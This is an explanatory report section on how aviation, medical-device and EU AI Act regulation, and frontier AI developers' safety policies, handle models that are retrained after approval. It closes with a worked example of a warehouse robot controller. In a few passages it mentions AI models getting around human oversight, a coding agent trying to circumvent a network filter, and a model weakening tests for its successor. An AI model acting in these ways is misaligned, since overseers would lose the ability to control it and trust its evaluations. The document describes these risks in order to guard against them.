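Most of the gates described so far exist only in research papers, but regulators already have to deal with learned systems that change after approval. Aviation regulators want developers to freeze a model before approval, so that any later version counts as a change to the design. The US Food and Drug Administration and the EU's AI Act let developers describe changes in advance and then make them without a new approval. None of these regimes requires a formal proof about a learned model.

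### Aviation: freeze the model first

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance covers only models that are "frozen" at approval and excludes online learning, in which a model keeps adjusting its weights while in use. It is not binding law, but EASA can apply it in individual certification projects.

A developer can still retrain a frozen model on the ground and install the new version, but the new weights are a change to an approved design. For aircraft, EASA or a design organisation it has approved must sign off on the change. EASA generally handles changes that could appreciably affect airworthiness. In air traffic control, the service provider assesses the change and the authority approves it.

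EASA calls the evidence it wants "learning assurance". Engineers trace each line of ordinary aircraft software back to a requirement, but nobody can do this with a network's weights. The developer must instead show that the training data are correct and representative, that the model performs well on data it has not seen, and that it is robust in all foreseeable conditions. The developer must also define those conditions in an operational design domain, which serves much the same purpose as the input domain of a proof.

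One of EASA's objectives concerns generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its development data. Such a bound is a statistical certificate, so it depends on the new data coming from the same distribution as the development data. EASA (2026) also lists robustness testing, monitoring of performance in service, and configuration control, which tracks exactly which version is installed. A developer could use a formal proof as part of the evidence for robustness, but EASA does not require one.

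EASA is less strict about AI tools that people use on the ground. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. By the same reasoning, engineers can accept a proof from an untrusted verifier once a small program has checked the accompanying certificate.

EASA requires the model to be frozen and also limits the harm the model could do. Aviation grades components by assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA initially accepts supervised learning (training on labelled examples) only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning only at level D. It says this is because some methods of showing compliance at the highest levels are not yet available.

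These limits keep learned models away from the failure rates that are hardest to test. For large aircraft, a failure with "major" consequences, the category that corresponds to level C, may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the zero-failure bound, certifying that rate at 95% confidence takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 test units could complete in about four months. The limit for catastrophic failures is 10,000 times stricter, which puts it out of reach of such tests. (Regulators don't actually assign failure rates to software. The assurance level determines how rigorous its development has to be.)

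The industry standard that will supply the details has the same restriction. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the drafting committee's presentation to American regulators, describes a first edition limited to "non-adaptive" models trained offline by supervised learning. The draft covers aircraft components up to level C. For air traffic equipment, it goes one level higher than EASA's guidance allows, so a system could meet the standard and still be too critical for EASA to accept.

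The committee describes its approach as performance-based, since safety in machine learning comes down to "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The standard therefore allows for some errors, and the question is whether the rest of the aircraft can tolerate them. The committee planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A study of how the standard could cover reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

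In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) called for separate assurance methods for "learned" AI, which is static, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's warning that learning AI may adapt in ways that weaken its "original safety profile".

EASA has since begun turning its guidance into rules, and proposed the first set in November 2025, partly to bring the AI Act's requirements into aviation. According to *Christmas Challenge*, a post on the industry blog 120magl, the draft excludes online learning and any system whose failure could be catastrophic. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* likewise reports that the proposal rules out continuous learning in safety-related systems. A second proposal, expected in 2026 according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*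 (2025), is meant to apply the framework to each area of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA also proposed a new edition of its guidance that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. A developer can train a policy by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it, so adding reinforcement learning does not necessarily mean allowing a model to learn in flight. EASA does not mention learning in operation in its announcement.

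The essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes two ways the new edition would make approval easier. A developer could run a system in "shadow operations", where it receives real data but does not control anything. A system that demonstrably made flying safer overall could also qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, unless its failure could be catastrophic. The 2024 edition did not allow this reduction. The change accounts for the harm of rejecting an imperfect system when the alternative is worse, but showing an overall benefit requires good data on the accidents the system prevents, and such accidents are rare.

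### Medicine: approve the changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan, under a law passed in 2022. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA's guidance asks for three things:

- A description of each planned modification, including whether people or software will carry it out and whether every device will get the same update.
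- A protocol that fixes the data, the retraining method, the tests, the pass marks and the way updates reach users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, separately and together.

The manufacturer has to choose the acceptance tests before it has seen any of the new versions. Its plan for future changes can cover software that retrains itself, which EASA's 2024 guidance does not allow. The manufacturer needs a new authorisation for a change outside the plan, and generally for a change to the plan itself. If a new version fails the tests, the manufacturer has to keep the old one.

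A 2019 FDA discussion paper gave the example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Under a plan agreed in advance, the manufacturer could retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, as long as it detected at least as many real emergencies as before. The FDA would have to review any new claim that the software could predict an emergency 15 minutes ahead.

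The evidence for each update is mostly statistical. Suppose a plan requires the software to detect at least 90% of emergencies, and the manufacturer tests each version on 500 new emergencies. A version has to detect about 92% of them to show with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement, so a version whose true detection rate is 92% would pass only about half the time.

A plan can meet all three requirements and still allow the slow decline that Feng and colleagues designed their gates to limit. If a model is updated monthly for five years and every version is slightly below 90%, about three of the 60 versions will pass by luck. The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* identifies a "significant gap" in statistical tools for retraining medical models as new patient data arrive while keeping the evaluation rigorous.

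### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as hiring software and AI safety components in certain products. Before selling such a system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

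If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial. The provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data the system later learns from. For example, hiring software that learns from the careers of people it recommended gets no information about the people it wrongly rejected.

The Act requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider sets in advance. It also requires technical documentation, a quality management system and monitoring after sale. A statistical certificate could show that a system meets such a threshold, but the Act does not set the violation rate or the confidence level.

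The AI Act's main weakness here is that most providers of stand-alone systems, including hiring software, assess themselves. The FDA can reject a plan that is too vague, but a provider under the AI Act could describe its planned changes as "periodic retraining to maintain accuracy", and no outside body would necessarily ask how far the system might drift.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

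### Developers of frontier models

Developers of the most capable language models mostly set their own rules for when to test again. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared several of these developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically schedule evaluations during training and before and after deployment. The policies also set conditions under which the developer would stop if it could not manage the risks.

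It is hard to decide how large an update must be to need a full evaluation. Anthropic's 2025 policy, which it rewrote in February 2026, required one when effective computing power had risen fourfold since the last full evaluation, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Measuring from that evaluation prevents a developer from avoiding the rule with many small updates. Three updates that each multiply effective computing power by 1.5 raise it to 3.4 times its original level, and a fourth takes it past the threshold. But computing power is a poor proxy for safety, since a brief round of fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

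OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, including a Californian law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Under the framework, the process applies to models the company has released and to some used only inside the company, where the risk is that they might get around human oversight. Internal use matters because developers increasingly use models to help build later ones.

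Some developers and researchers want to organise the evidence as a safety case, an idea that comes from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough both to develop and to deploy.

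For example, a developer might argue that a coding agent will not send customers' data to outsiders because it can only reach the internet through a filter that blocks unapproved addresses, and because it rarely tried to get around the filter in tests. Engineers might be able to prove that the filter's code blocks those addresses. But the claim about the agent's behaviour depends on tests of particular weights, so the developer has to repeat those tests after every update.

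*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of three developers' policies, quotes Anthropic's commitment to write an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced those risks to acceptable levels. In September 2026, OpenAI applied the idea earlier, to training, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A model that uses tools during reinforcement learning can do harm before anyone decides whether to release it, so a safety case written for release comes too late to cover that risk.

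Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the figures include only work under human supervision. Even so, if a model helps write the tests for its successor, a fault in the model could also weaken the tests. It is harder to keep the evaluator out of the system's reach, as Wu and colleagues require, when the system does part of the evaluators' work.

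Frontier developers' evidence of safety consists of evaluations, safeguards around the model, monitoring and expert judgement. None of them appears to claim a formal proof about how a whole language model behaves. Most of their evidence is not a statistical certificate either, because the test prompts are not drawn at random from the queries users will send.

### A robot controller that retrains every week

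Suppose a warehouse has 20 robots that carry boxes among people. A neural network chooses each robot's speed and direction, and the developer retrains the network every week on recent recordings. The figures in this example are illustrative.

The most important constraint is that a robot must have stopped before a person reaches it. A speed limiter outside the network enforces this, in the same way as a shield. A scanner measures the distance d to the nearest person in metres, and the limiter allows a speed of v metres per second only if

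d ≥ 0.05 + 0.1v + v²/4 + 1.6(0.1 + v/2)

The first term allows for scanner error. The second is how far the robot can travel during the delay of up to a tenth of a second between the last safe reading and the start of braking. The third is the braking distance at a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The fourth is how far a person walking at 1.6 metres per second can get before the robot stops. At 2 metres per second, the robot needs 3.01 metres of clear space. The limiter brakes if the distance drops below the required value.

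Engineers can prove that this rule enforces the constraint under the stated assumptions. As with other shields, the proof remains valid after every retraining.

The developer also wants the robots to keep their boxes from falling. Whether a stack falls depends on how people packed it, which nobody can model exactly, so the developer tests this constraint statistically. Boxes may fall in at most one delivery in 1,000. Ten years of weekly retraining produce 520 versions. To keep the chance of ever approving a bad version below 5%, the developer allows each test about a 0.01% chance of wrongly approving a version. Each version must therefore complete about 9,250 random simulated deliveries without dropping anything.

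The simulator generates new deliveries each week. The retraining program cannot change the simulator, the pass mark or the record of past tests. If a new version fails the test, the robots keep using the old one. Even a version that drops a box only once in 10,000 deliveries fails about 60% of the time.

If each robot makes 200 deliveries a day, the fleet makes 28,000 a week, and the limit in a valid certificate still allows a box to fall in 28 of them. If that is too many, the developer could set a limit ten times stricter, but certifying the system would then take ten times as many simulated deliveries.

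The certificate also covers only simulated deliveries, so the developer installs each new version on one robot for a day before updating the rest. This trial can reveal a serious fault, but a day without a fallen box shows only that the drop rate is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. The developer then continues monitoring across the fleet. If deliveries are independent and boxes fall at the permitted rate, 45 or more drops would occur in only about one week in 500, so that many would be a good reason to return to the previous version and investigate.

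An aviation regulator would treat each weekly version as a new design change. Under a plan like the FDA's, the developer could get approval for the retraining procedure and the test once, and would need a new assessment only for changes outside the plan:

| Change | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| New weights from the usual weekly retraining | Run the planned test |
| A new network design or a new camera | Get a new assessment, unless the plan covers it |
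| A change to the speed limiter | Prove the constraint again and get a new assessment |
| Heavier loads that reduce braking to 1.5 metres per second squared | Change the formula, prove the constraint again and get a new assessment |
| A change to the simulator or the pass mark | Get approval for a new plan |
| A move from the warehouse to a hospital | Get a new assessment, because people and loads will differ |
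| Learning continuously between the weekly tests | Stop, because the new weights have not passed any test |

The heavier loads are easy to overlook because the developer may not have changed any software. With the weaker brakes, a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs 3.88 metres of clear space, but the old limiter still allows that speed with only 3.01 metres clear.

Several dangers remain even if the developer does all this. The scanner may miss someone lying on the floor. A person running at 4 metres per second covers 4.4 metres before the robot can stop, but the formula allows for only 1.76 metres. Someone may step out from behind a shelf one metre away, when the robot needs 1.25 metres to stop even if the person stands still. The component that prevents collisions may also cause some of the drops, because sudden braking can throw boxes off the robot.

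Retraining can make these dangers more common without breaking any rule. If a new version learns to save time by driving close to the ends of shelves, people will step out in front of the robots more often. The proof would still be correct, and the new version could still pass the test for fallen boxes. The developer would notice the change only by monitoring how often the limiter brakes, but could instead guard against it by adding a rule that slows the robots near shelf ends.
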